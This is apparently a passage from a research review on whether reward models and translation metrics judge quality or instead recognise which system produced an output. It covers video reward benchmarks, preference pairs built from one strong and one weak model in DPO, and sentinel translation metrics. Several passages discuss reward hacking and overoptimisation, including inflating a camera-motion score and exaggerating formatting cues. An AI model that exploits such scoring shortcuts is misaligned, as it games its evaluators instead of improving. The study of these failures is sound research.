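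### Changing one property of a clip

To remove the generator as a cue, *IsoVRBench* starts from a clip made by the video model Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, called the anchor, and uses one of eight interventions to produce a worse version. The anchor counts as the better clip by construction, so the pairs need no human labels. Five interventions change one property and keep the generator fixed. The other three replace the generator with a weaker one, so the two clips come from different generators, much as in ordinary preference data. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each intervention.

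| Intervention | What changes | People | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments of the clip appear in a different order | 100% | 60.8% |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 frames each repeat until the next, so motion stutters | 93% | 71.6% |
| Motion Re-gen | The same generator redraws the motion between fixed frames | 100% | 84.7% |
| Attribute Edit | The clip follows a prompt with one attribute altered or removed | 98% | 78.9% |
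| Reduced Steps | The generator refines the clip from noise in 8 steps instead of 50 | 84% | 80.5% |
| Weaker generator (three versions) | A smaller Wan model makes the clip | 98–100% | 76.3–89.6% |

The human figures come from 45 pairs per intervention. Chance is 50%, and ties count as errors for the reward models.

The reward models did worst on frame order. The best, VideoReward, scored 60.8%, while people made no mistakes. Six of the nine scored below chance, and four still did when the researchers left out ties. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, also did poorly, scoring 58.9%. Shekhar, Bhattacharya and colleagues likewise argue in *GT-SVJ* that reward models built on vision-language models miss subtle changes over time. Giving the models more frames raised VideoReward to 66.1% but made GPT-4.1 worse.

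A benchmark with mixed generators may reveal little about this weakness, as PickScore shows. PickScore scores each frame separately, so it cannot follow events. It still picked the stronger generator's clip in 89.6% of pairs for one of the generator substitutions, but scored 45.0% on shuffled clips. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in the same order as how well they pick the stronger generator's clip in that substitution, and its ranking has almost no relation to their ranking on frame order.

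Asking annotators about a single property does not isolate it either. The researchers had people compare the visual quality of anchors with that of clips whose motion the generator had redrawn. Raters chose the anchor in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they compared single frames from such clips, they preferred the anchor's frame in none of 17 pairs. The motion had affected their judgment of visual quality, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn the same bias.

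Constructed pairs can introduce artefacts of their own. A shuffled clip has abrupt cuts where its segments meet, and a clip with held frames contains exact repeats. A model could learn to detect these cuts and repeats without tracking what happens in the clip. The raters confirmed that people can perceive the changes, but a trained model may detect them differently.

### What training on these pairs changed

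The researchers trained two reward models on 160,000 intervention pairs, 20,000 for each intervention. IsoVRM-Q2 started from Qwen2-VL-2B, the same small vision-language model that VideoReward started from, and used no human preference labels. IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward, so it combines training on human preferences with training on intervention pairs.

On new prompts with the same interventions, both improved greatly. Accuracy on shuffled clips rose from VideoReward's 60.8% to 84.9% for IsoVRM-Q2 and 89.5% for IsoVRM-VR. The results on human preferences were more mixed:

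| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | VBench-2.0 (11,029 pairs) | MJ-Bench-Video (116 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, human labels | 73.2% | 69.9% | 56.3% | 66.4% |
| IsoVRM-Q2, intervention pairs | 71.5% | 67.9% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| IsoVRM-VR, both | 73.3% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 69.0% |

IsoVRM-Q2 lost to VideoReward on three of the four benchmarks, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. Adding intervention pairs to human labels helped on VBench-2.0, made no real difference on VideoGen-RewardBench and hurt on GenAI-Bench. The gain on MJ-Bench-Video was three pairs out of 116. Neither new model reached the names-only accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench or GenAI-Bench. The same comparison isn't possible on VBench-2.0, because the figures here cover a larger set of pairs than the 2,494 on which names alone scored 78.2%.

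A further experiment removed the generator substitutions from IsoVRM-Q2's training data, so the model could not learn from its training pairs that one generator tends to beat another. It still scored 69.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench and 66.3% on GenAI-Bench, less than two points below the full version. This is the study's best evidence that a reward model can predict a good part of human preference without learning a source prior. A model that learns to spot stuttering or poor detail may favour the better generators simply because their clips have fewer of these flaws.

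The large gain on VBench-2.0 is harder to interpret. VideoReward and IsoVRM-VR both rank the four generators in the same order as people do, but VideoReward barely separates the bottom two, while IsoVRM-VR exaggerates the gaps. Kling wins 81.2% of its comparisons under IsoVRM-VR and 64.6% under human judgment, while CogVideo wins 9.7% under IsoVRM-VR and 28.1% under human judgment. On average, IsoVRM-VR's win rates are further from the human ones than VideoReward's are. Part of the gain may therefore come from more consistently giving higher scores to the generators that people usually prefer. This can't be checked on VBench-2.0 because it has no preference pairs in which both videos come from the same generator.

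### Generators trained against each reward model

A reward model's mistakes matter most when developers optimise against its scores. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores while people see a marked fall in quality. *IsoVRBench* compares the effects of the three reward models by fine-tuning three copies of the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, one against each. For each prompt, the training method generates eight clips and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

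Human raters then compared clips from the three fine-tuned generators on 80 held-out prompts. They judged all three pairings for every prompt and went through the whole set three times. The generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 won 55.4% of its 480 appearances, the one trained with IsoVRM-VR won 51.2%, and the one trained with VideoReward won 43.3%.

The raters did not agree much. Two passes over the same comparison gave the same verdict 59.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18. Random clicking is an unlikely cause, because within a pass the three choices for a prompt formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) in only 2.1% of cases, compared with 25% for random choices. The raters seem to have had different tastes, or the clips were close in quality.

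The differences between generators are correspondingly uncertain. In direct comparisons, the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 beat the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 62.5% if those decisions are treated as independent, but it is probably wider because they are repeated judgments of only 80 pairs of clips. The result makes it plausible that intervention pairs can replace human labels for this purpose, but a larger study could find no advantage for IsoVRM-Q2.

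VBench-2.0 also has automatic scores for its 18 properties, and their average rose from 47.3 for the original generator to 49.0 after training with VideoReward, 49.8 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 51.5 with IsoVRM-VR. Much of the advantage over VideoReward comes from one property, multi-view consistency, where the generator scored 33.4 after training with VideoReward, 70.3 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 70.0 with IsoVRM-VR. *VBench-2.0* computes this score by multiplying the number of visual features that match between frames by the speed of the camera. A generator could therefore raise it by moving the camera faster, as long as enough features still matched.

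The per-property scores in *IsoVRBench* contradict its statement that removing multi-view consistency alone would reverse IsoVRM-VR's lead over VideoReward. Without multi-view consistency, the lead shrinks from 2.5 points to about 0.6. It becomes a deficit of about 0.4 only if diversity is removed too. The benchmark measures diversity on just ten prompts. For IsoVRM-Q2, removing multi-view consistency alone does turn a lead of 0.8 points into a deficit of about 1.3. The generator trained with VideoReward was also better at changing the position of objects as the prompt required, scoring 47.8 against 36.2 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 30.4 with IsoVRM-VR.

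## Preference pairs made from one strong and one weak model

In three of *IsoVRBench*'s interventions, a clip counts as worse only because a weaker generator made it. Developers of language models use the same rule to label whole datasets. They give each prompt to a large model and a small one, usually from the same family, and mark the large model's answer as better without comparing the two. The source system alone then determines the label, so the large model's source prior is 100%, there are no counter-prior pairs, and a predictor given only the models' names matches every label.

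*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues for making preference pairs from one strong and one weak model. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta), even when neither is better than its own. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, October 2026) replies that two fixed models also differ consistently in style, and that the trained model can learn the style instead.

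### Model size in place of a judge

Geng and colleagues started from the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model. For 271,000 prompts, its developers collected answers, many from models with around 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This required no judge and used about 6% as much computation to generate the answers.

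They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the strong-weak pairs and to 63.0 with the original ones. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and might reward style. But the average over the other ten benchmarks still rose by a little over four points with either dataset, and accuracy on the MATH test rose from 31.2% to 42.6% with both, which pleasing a judge can't explain.

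GPT-4o's verdicts matched the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. When the researchers used those verdicts as the labels, the average was 62.9, about the same as before. In this experiment, then, the size rule did no measurable harm compared with GPT-4o's verdicts, even though it made the source a perfect predictor of the label.

The rule does not work for every pair of models. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's quality ratings grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training a model to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. They suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the trained model's own that training pushed it away from good behaviour.

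*Olmo 3* (2025) combines preference pairs labelled by model size with pairs judged by GPT, because the two kinds improved different tasks. Length could serve as a cue in both. The preferred answer was longer by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the size-labelled pairs, and by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs.

### The evaluator inside DPO

These experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO still defines a score for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, which *RewardBench* (2024) gives as:

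$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The score therefore measures how much more likely training has made an answer. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. *RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models, uses this score to test DPO-trained models.

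Since the evaluator and the writer are the same model, a shortcut in the scores can change what the model writes. Geng and colleagues showed this with Llama-3.2-3B, which normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 4.4 when trained to imitate the three-heading answers, and 6.1 when trained on pairs with three headings in both answers.

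The researchers had defined quality as the number of headings, so they count this result as support for their hypothesis. But DPO cannot distinguish the differences its users care about from the ones they don't. If the larger of two models happens to use one more heading per answer, training could exaggerate that difference in the same way.

### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues calculated how well a single stylistic feature reveals which model wrote an answer. Suppose a yes/no feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p$ of the strong model's answers and a share $q$ of the weak model's. A predictor picks the answer that has the feature, and picks at random when both answers have it or neither does.

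Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the strong model's answer has the feature, $b$ the share in which only the weak model's does, and $c$ the share in which both do. The predictor is always right in the first case, always wrong in the second, and right half the time otherwise:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + \frac{1 - a - b}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

Since $p = a + c$ and $q = b + c$, the difference $a - b$ equals $p - q$. If the weak model uses the feature more often, the predictor can bet on the answer without it, so only the size of the gap matters:

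$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p - q|}{2}$$

The published proof assumes that the two models write their answers independently, but the formula holds without that assumption.

If the label always favors the strong model, a predictor can do well by picking the answer with bullet points and guessing when both or neither have them. For example, the strong model might use bullet points in 90% of its answers and the weak model in 30%. If the answers are independent, only the strong model's answer has bullet points in 63% of pairs, only the weak model's does in 3%, and the remaining 34% are ties. The predictor is then right in 63% plus half of 34%, or 80%, of pairs. Correctness is also a yes/no feature, so the same formula applies. If the strong model is right on 80% of prompts and the weak one on 60%, correctness predicts the label only 60% of the time, which makes it a worse guide than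 bullet points.

An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts are maths and half are chat. In maths, the strong model uses a feature in 90% of answers and the weak model in 10%, a gap of +0.8. In chat the rates are reversed, so the gap is −0.8. Overall, both models use the feature half the time, so it appears to predict the label no better than chance (50%). Within each domain, however, it predicts the label 90% of the time, and a language model can easily tell maths prompts from chat prompts. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the gaps come from the two models.

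Geng and colleagues had allowed for misleading signals in a mathematical model of their own. In it, a student and two teachers are linear classifiers, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Given enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student very probably improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 s$$

The three $\alpha$ values measure how closely the better teacher ($\alpha_c$), the worse teacher ($\alpha_r$) and the student ($\alpha_0$) match the truth, with 1 for a perfect match. The quantity $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards mistakes the student already makes. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.6 and 0.5, the left side is 0.036, so the student can still improve if $s$ is below 0.045, even though it is already better than both teachers.

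For most pairs of teachers, $s$ is close to zero because unrelated errors rarely align in high dimensions. The disagreement is about whether real generators resemble such teachers. Curci and colleagues argue that they do not, because a difference in style between two fixed models pushes in the same direction on every example.

### Tests with single pairs of models

Curci and colleagues took the prompts of an existing preference dataset, in which many models had written the answers and a language-model judge had ranked them. They replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. The original dataset was designed for OLMo2-1B-SFT, and training that model on it raised the average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Replacement data from five different model pairs changed that score by a mean of −0.14 points, and the best pair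 raised it by only 0.67.

The pattern was similar for six other models. The original data improved each model's average by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B improved three of the models and made the other three worse.

Length was an obvious cue in some of the data. The preferred answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. But it was longer in fewer than half of the OLMo 2 pairs, and these pairs did not help OLMo2-1B-SFT either.

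The researchers therefore recorded 11 formatting features of answers to grade-school maths problems, including bold text, numbered lists and the markers around the final answer. They left out length. A logistic regression on these features separated preferred from rejected answers with an AUC of 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another, a pair they had chosen as an extreme case.

If the task requires an answer marker and the larger model includes it more often, the marker is partly a sign of quality. Curci and colleagues argue that a required marker would appear in both answers and so could not separate them, but that is true only if both models follow instructions equally well.

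They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which DPO's implicit score is higher for the preferred answer. It was about 27 points higher with single pairs than with the original data, although the resulting models did worse on benchmarks. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, where the score improves without a matching improvement in ability. This fits the source-cue explanation, but labels can be easy to predict for other reasons. For example, a large quality gap between two generators is easier to learn than a judge's noisy verdicts on answers of similar quality. The researchers treat the quality gap as equal in the two settings, even though different models wrote the answers.

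Curci and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on their Qwen 2.5 pairs. Its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on OLMo 2's own preference data. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pairs, and their OLMo 2 model had only 1 billion parameters. They also added lower learning rates to their search because single-pair data often damaged models at higher ones. A model trained at a very low rate changes little, so an average change near zero may partly mean that the model learned little. Training the 1B model on the Qwen 2.5 pairs and the 7B model on the Qwen3 pairs would show whether the generators or the trained model explain the conflict.

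### What reasoning models learn from such pairs

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found more support for the practice in models that write out their reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs in which the rejected solutions always came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and the preferred ones came from six stronger models in turn. Nemotron-8B did about equally well on maths whichever of the six they used. On science and programming, which the training data did not cover, it improved steadily as the model that wrote the preferred solutions got stronger.

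A language-model judge rated the solutions on a five-point scale. The preferred solutions scored higher on step coherence (how well each step follows from the last), by 0.96 points with s1-7B and 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. The study did not measure how recognisable the sources were, but solutions by a 49-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model from another family are probably easy to tell apart. If so, a strong source cue does not necessarily prevent useful learning.

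In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the source cue by taking both solutions from Nemotron-4B. They built four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions. All four raised average maths accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. A gain of a point or so after DPO is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what the labels represent. Reversing the labels did make a difference for Geng and colleagues, whose Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.4 points when trained to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's and lost 0.7 when trained to prefer the smaller model's.

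Lee and colleagues also took a set of 16,500 pairs, all pairing s1-32B with s1-3B, and chose the 5,000 with the largest gap in step coherence. Training on these worked about as well as training on the full set. Every pair has the same two sources, so the source can't explain why some pairs are more useful than others. Step coherence might, but not if 5,000 random pairs would have worked equally well.

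### Pools of generators

Drawing answers from many models weakens a stylistic cue, because the feature that marks the preferred answer in one pair may mark the rejected answer in the next. In the formula, the average gap replaces $p - q$. Suppose three strong models use bullet points in 90%, 50% and 10% of their answers, and three weak ones in 30%, 50% and 70%. In pairs from the first strong model and the first weak one, bullet points predict the preferred answer with 80% accuracy. If every strong model meets every weak one equally often, the average rate is 50% on both sides, and bullet points no longer help predict which answer is preferred. Using many models does not remove a habit that strong models share, such as writing longer answers.

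Curci and colleagues tested two pools of models without a judge. The first contained seven models from the earlier single pairs. The second contained nine models, grouped into three tiers by benchmark score, and the researchers always labeled the answer from the higher tier as preferred. The table shows the change, in points, in the average score across seven benchmarks.

| Trained model | Original data | Average single pair | Seven-model pool | Nine-model pool |
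|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The nine-model pool beat the average single pair for three of the four models, but not for Mistral-7B. Much of its advantage came from IFEval, which tests instruction following, where the four models gained between 2.3 and 9.1 points. Over the other six benchmarks, the pool did better than single pairs for Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma2-2B and worse for the other two. IFEval was also one of the three tests used to rank the generators, so the preferred answers came from models that were good at following instructions. That could explain the gain even if the source cue didn't change.

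The seven-model pool is a cleaner test of diversity because it reuses the same generators. It gained at most 0.4 points over the average single pair, and for each trained model at least one single pair did better than the pool.

Neither pool hides which model wrote each answer. In the nine-model version, top-tier models always win and bottom-tier models always lose, so an evaluator that recognised all nine could predict every label. Using nine models only makes this shortcut harder to learn, because the evaluator must recognise nine styles instead of the difference between two. Removing the shortcut would require pairs in which the weaker model's answer is preferred. A judge labels some pairs this way, which may be one reason the original data did better.

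### Human solutions against machine solutions

Each maths pair in *RewardBench* contrasts a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, objected that the two solutions look different. People often skip steps, according to the project page, so a reward model could pick the correct solution by recognising terse writing.

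In RewardMATH, an alternative to *RewardBench*'s maths pairs, GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, which is then compared with nine incorrect ones from various models. The reward model must score the correct one highest, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time instead of 50%. *AceMath* (2024) reports that the reward model ArmoRM scored 98.7% on *RewardBench*'s maths pairs but 20.5% on RewardMATH, while InternLM2-7B scored 94.9% and 37.3%.

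The comparisons themselves must be harder, because their larger number does not explain such a drop. A reward model that errs in 1.3% of comparisons would still rank the correct solution first on at least 88% of problems, even if each error fell on a different problem. But RewardMATH changed both the correct and the incorrect solutions, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from removing human writing.

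*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, separates the two changes. The researchers had 14 reward models each pick the best of up to 1,024 solutions. They measured overoptimisation, which is how far the rewards of the chosen solutions drift from their actual accuracy, and checked how well different benchmark designs predicted it. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation between reward models that the benchmark score accounts for.

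| Correct solution | Incorrect one from GPT-4 | Incorrect one from a random model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Each change helps somewhat, but together they turn a nearly useless benchmark into an informative one. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so the improvement from rewriting may come from matching length and detail as much as from hiding who wrote the solution. Even in the best of these four designs, GPT-4o wrote every correct solution, so its style remains a source cue for any reward model that can detect it.

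## Machine translation metrics and the systems they were not trained on

An evaluator that has only learned to recognise familiar systems should be less accurate on new ones. Since 2007, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual contest for automatic metrics, in which metrics trained on earlier years' translations score the latest systems' output. Experiments on machine translation show that metrics rely on surface cues and on how hard a text is to translate, and that they can lose accuracy on unfamiliar systems. But no experiment shows a trained metric identifying a system and scoring it by its past performance.

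### How metrics learn and how researchers test them

Most learned metrics are neural networks trained to reproduce human ratings. The network receives a translation, usually with the original text and often with a reference, a human translation used as a standard. Metrics that don't use a reference are called reference-free metrics or quality estimators.

WMT has used two main kinds of rating. In Direct Assessment, annotators rate each translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each error with its type and severity, and the score typically drops by 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Both datasets include translations from many systems of unequal quality, so a metric trained on them could learn to recognize which system produced a translation and score it by that system's usual quality.

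Testing a metric is called meta-evaluation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes it as a function that takes the metric's scores and human scores for the same translations and returns one number, usually higher for a better metric. The function is often a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Researchers compute it over either individual translations or the systems' average scores.

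Correlations over system averages can depend on very few systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 contest, where 22 systems translated from English to German. The reference-free metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but this fell to −0.01 after they removed two outlying systems, because the high correlation had come from detecting unusually bad output.

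### Sentinel metrics

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces sentinel metrics, which are evaluators that lack information needed to judge a translation properly. One receives only the translation, one only the original text and one only the reference. All three use the same kind of neural network as ordinary metrics and were trained on WMT ratings collected between 2017 and 2022. The original-only and reference-only sentinels give every translation of a sentence the same score, so they cannot tell a good translation from a bad one.

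The translation-only sentinel would have come tenth of 33 in the 2023 contest's ranking for individual translations. Its average correlation of 0.626 was slightly above the 0.622 of COMET and BLEURT-20, two established metrics that compare the translation with a reference.

The sentinels' ranks depend heavily on which translations the correlation compares. It can pool all translations, or it can cover only translations of the same original text, or only translations by the same system, and then average over the groups. These are the ranks for Chinese to English, where metrics without a significant difference share a rank:

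| Metric | All pooled | Same original text | Same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Original-only sentinel | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 1 | 9 |

GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors and is not trained on human ratings. It ranks below all three sentinels when the correlation is pooled across all translations, but ties for first place when the correlation is computed only among translations of the same text. Perrella and colleagues suggest that trained metrics, like the sentinels, have learned which sentences are hard to translate. For example, most systems may make errors on a sentence full of names, so a metric can raise its pooled correlation by giving low scores to any translation with many names.

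### What each grouping rewards

Suppose systems A and B both translate an easy sentence and a hard one. Human raters give A 90 for the easy sentence and 70 for the hard one, and give B 80 and 60. One evaluator considers only which sentence was translated, so it gives both translations of the easy sentence 85 and both translations of the hard one 65. Another considers only which system produced the translation, so it gives both of A's translations 80 and both of B's 70. The four translations form six pairs, and the table shows how often each evaluator picks the translation that humans rated higher, counting a tie as half.

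| Evaluator uses | All six pairs | Same original text | Same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence | 83% | 50% | 100% |
| Only the system | 67% | 100% | 50% |

Pooling rewards both evaluators, although neither judges a translation. An evaluator that used both facts could order all six pairs correctly.

Perrella and colleagues recommend comparing translations of the same text, so that a metric gains nothing from predicting which sentences are hard. The metric can still gain from identifying the system, because every such comparison is between two systems. Comparing translations by the same system removes that advantage but brings back the one from predicting difficulty.

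The translation-only sentinel ranked second when all the translations came from one system, where it should have done badly if it relied mainly on recognising systems. The original-only sentinel cannot recognise the system because it never receives the translation. The sentinels' high pooled ranks therefore show that they rely on cues to sentence difficulty, not on recognising systems. The translation-only sentinel's remaining correlation within a single original text could come from recognising systems or from judging how well the translation reads.

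### The translation-only sentinel in the 2025 study

A later study tested the sentinels on newer systems. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared four statistics on 26 metrics from the 2024 contest. The translation-only sentinel's rank varied with both the statistic and the language pair:

| Statistic | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
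| Pearson, all translations pooled | 10 | 8 | 19 |
| Pearson within each original text, averaged | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Ranking accuracy within each original text | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) | 16 | 7 | 21 |

PDP is the statistic that they propose. For every original text $s$ and every two systems $a$ and $b$, it takes the difference between the metric's scores $m$ and the difference between the human scores $h$, and then computes one correlation over all these differences:

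$$\text{PDP} = \text{corr}(m_{a,s} - m_{b,s},\; h_{a,s} - h_{b,s})$$

PDP compares only translations of the same text and gives more weight to large differences in quality, whereas ranking accuracy counts a trivial difference as much as a serious one. To show the effect, Dilanni and Deutsch used the English–German data to build perfect detectors, each for a single type of error. Annotators had marked 1,884 punctuation errors, which lowered the score by only 0.14 points each on average. A perfect punctuation detector came third of 23 detectors on ranking accuracy but had a PDP of only 0.04. A translation-only evaluator can find many small errors like these, which may explain why it comes sixth on ranking accuracy and sixteenth on PDP.

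For Spanish, by contrast, PDP gives the sentinel its best rank. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this result less reliable because many Spanish translations received perfect human scores, which left few differences to predict.

On the English–German data, the original-only sentinel had a correlation of exactly zero among translations of the same original text. But when the correlation was computed across all translations, the sentinel scored 0.262 and ranked thirteenth, ahead of BLEU, which compares each translation with a reference and scored 0.149.

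### Judging a translation on its own

An evaluator that sees only the translation can score well without using a shortcut. Translation quality has two broad parts: fluency, which is how natural and grammatical the text is, and adequacy, which is how well it conveys the meaning of the original. Poor fluency is a real fault, and a reader can detect it without the original text.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One*, split the MQM errors in five WMT test sets into fluency and adequacy errors. Ranking systems by fluency errors alone agreed with the full human score on 76% of system pairs on average, and ranking them by adequacy errors alone agreed on 96%. A perfect judge of fluency would therefore rank about three in four system pairs correctly without seeing the source text or recognising any system.

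Fluency could also explain the sentinel's score on individual translations. Its PDP on the English–German data was 0.223, below the 0.265 that a perfect detector of only grammar errors would reach. The score is therefore not evidence of anything more suspicious, though it does not prove that the sentinel judges grammar.

This defence has limits, because fluency and adequacy rank 26 to 33% of system pairs in opposite orders, depending on the test set. On those pairs, a fluency judge favours the system that distorts the meaning more. How often this matters depends on which systems are compared. The WMT systems differed more in adequacy than in fluency. When Shayegh and colleagues constructed artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, fluency's agreement with the full score rose to 82% and adequacy's fell to 62%. The same translation-only evaluator would look much better on such a set.

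### Tests on unfamiliar systems

In an early cross-system test, Albrecht and Hwa (2007) trained a metric on one year's systems and tested it on the next year's. Later researchers directly compared training on the tested system with training on other systems.

In *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2017) studied systems that turn structured data about restaurants and hotels into sentences. They developed an evaluator using 200 rated outputs from a system called LOLS, half for training and half for validation. Its scores for other LOLS outputs had a correlation of 0.341 with human ratings, compared with 0.097 for an evaluator trained on outputs from two other systems. Combining both sets of ratings gave 0.174, so adding the other systems' outputs seems to have lowered the correlation.

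Dušek and colleagues created artificial training examples by deleting, repeating or replacing words in sentences and lowering the ratings to match. Adding these examples, including damaged versions of human-written sentences, raised the correlation for the evaluator trained without LOLS outputs from 0.097 to 0.247. All the test outputs came from LOLS, so recognising the system could not have raised any of these correlations. The gap shows that features that predicted quality in one system's outputs predicted it poorly in another's.

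A larger test gave a more reassuring result, with one exception. In *Poor Man's Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) trained estimators on 500,000 English–German translations by a single system. The estimators predicted each translation's BLEU score, not human ratings, without access to the reference. One version used only the original text and the translation, while the full version also used features such as the translation system's confidence in its output. The table gives correlations with the actual BLEU scores, in percent, for four other translation systems.

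| System tested | Full version, transferred | Full version, trained on this system | Text only, transferred | Text only, trained on this system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16 convolutional | 54.2 | 57.3 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| WMT16 Transformer | 54.2 | 57.1 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| WMT17 convolutional | 58.7 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| T5-small | 19.8 | 72.9 | 43.8 | 70.9 |

On the first three systems, the full version lost only 2 to 3 points by not training on them. Both versions failed badly on T5-small, a general language model that translates when prompted. Unfamiliar confidence values probably explain part of the full version's drop, but the text-only version also lost 27 points. Source recognition cannot explain these failures, because the estimators trained on one system and so had no differences between systems to learn. They learned patterns specific to that system's translations, and most of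 these patterns carried over to similar systems but not to T5.

Evidence from another prompted language model is mixed. Dinh and Niehues (2023), in *Perturbation-based QE*, tested an estimator that labels each word as good or bad. It flagged 29.0% of the words translated in the wrong sense by a system familiar from its training data, but 17.7% of those by the language model Flan-UL2. For words with the wrong grammatical gender, it flagged 2.1% from the familiar system and 6.5% from Flan-UL2.

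### Unequal treatment of systems

The same metric score can correspond to different human ratings for different systems. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examined XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings in the 2023 contest. On Chinese–English translations, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system, Lan-BridgeMT, and −10.2 for the worst, NLLB-Greedy.

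To measure this, they fit a curve $f$ that converts metric scores into expected human ratings, using all systems together. A system's expected deviation is the difference between its average converted score and its average human rating:

$$ED(k) = \text{mean}(f(m_k)) - \text{mean}(h_k)$$

XCOMET underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.8 points and overrated NLLB-Greedy by 2.0, which moved NLLB-Greedy from fifteenth place to twelfth. The 2.8-point gap between these extremes is the metric's system dependence. When von Däniken and colleagues randomly split a single system's ratings into halves and treated each half as a separate system, the gap was at most 0.7 points, so chance explains little of the 2.8-point gap.

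But an imprecise metric can produce the same pattern. If a metric gave random scores, the curve would be flat at the overall average, and the metric would appear to underrate every good system and overrate every bad one. This may be why BLEU, which is not trained, has a system dependence of 4.2. The measure can also miss real source recognition. An evaluator that gave each translation its system's true average rating would have zero deviation for every system and so would appear perfectly fair.

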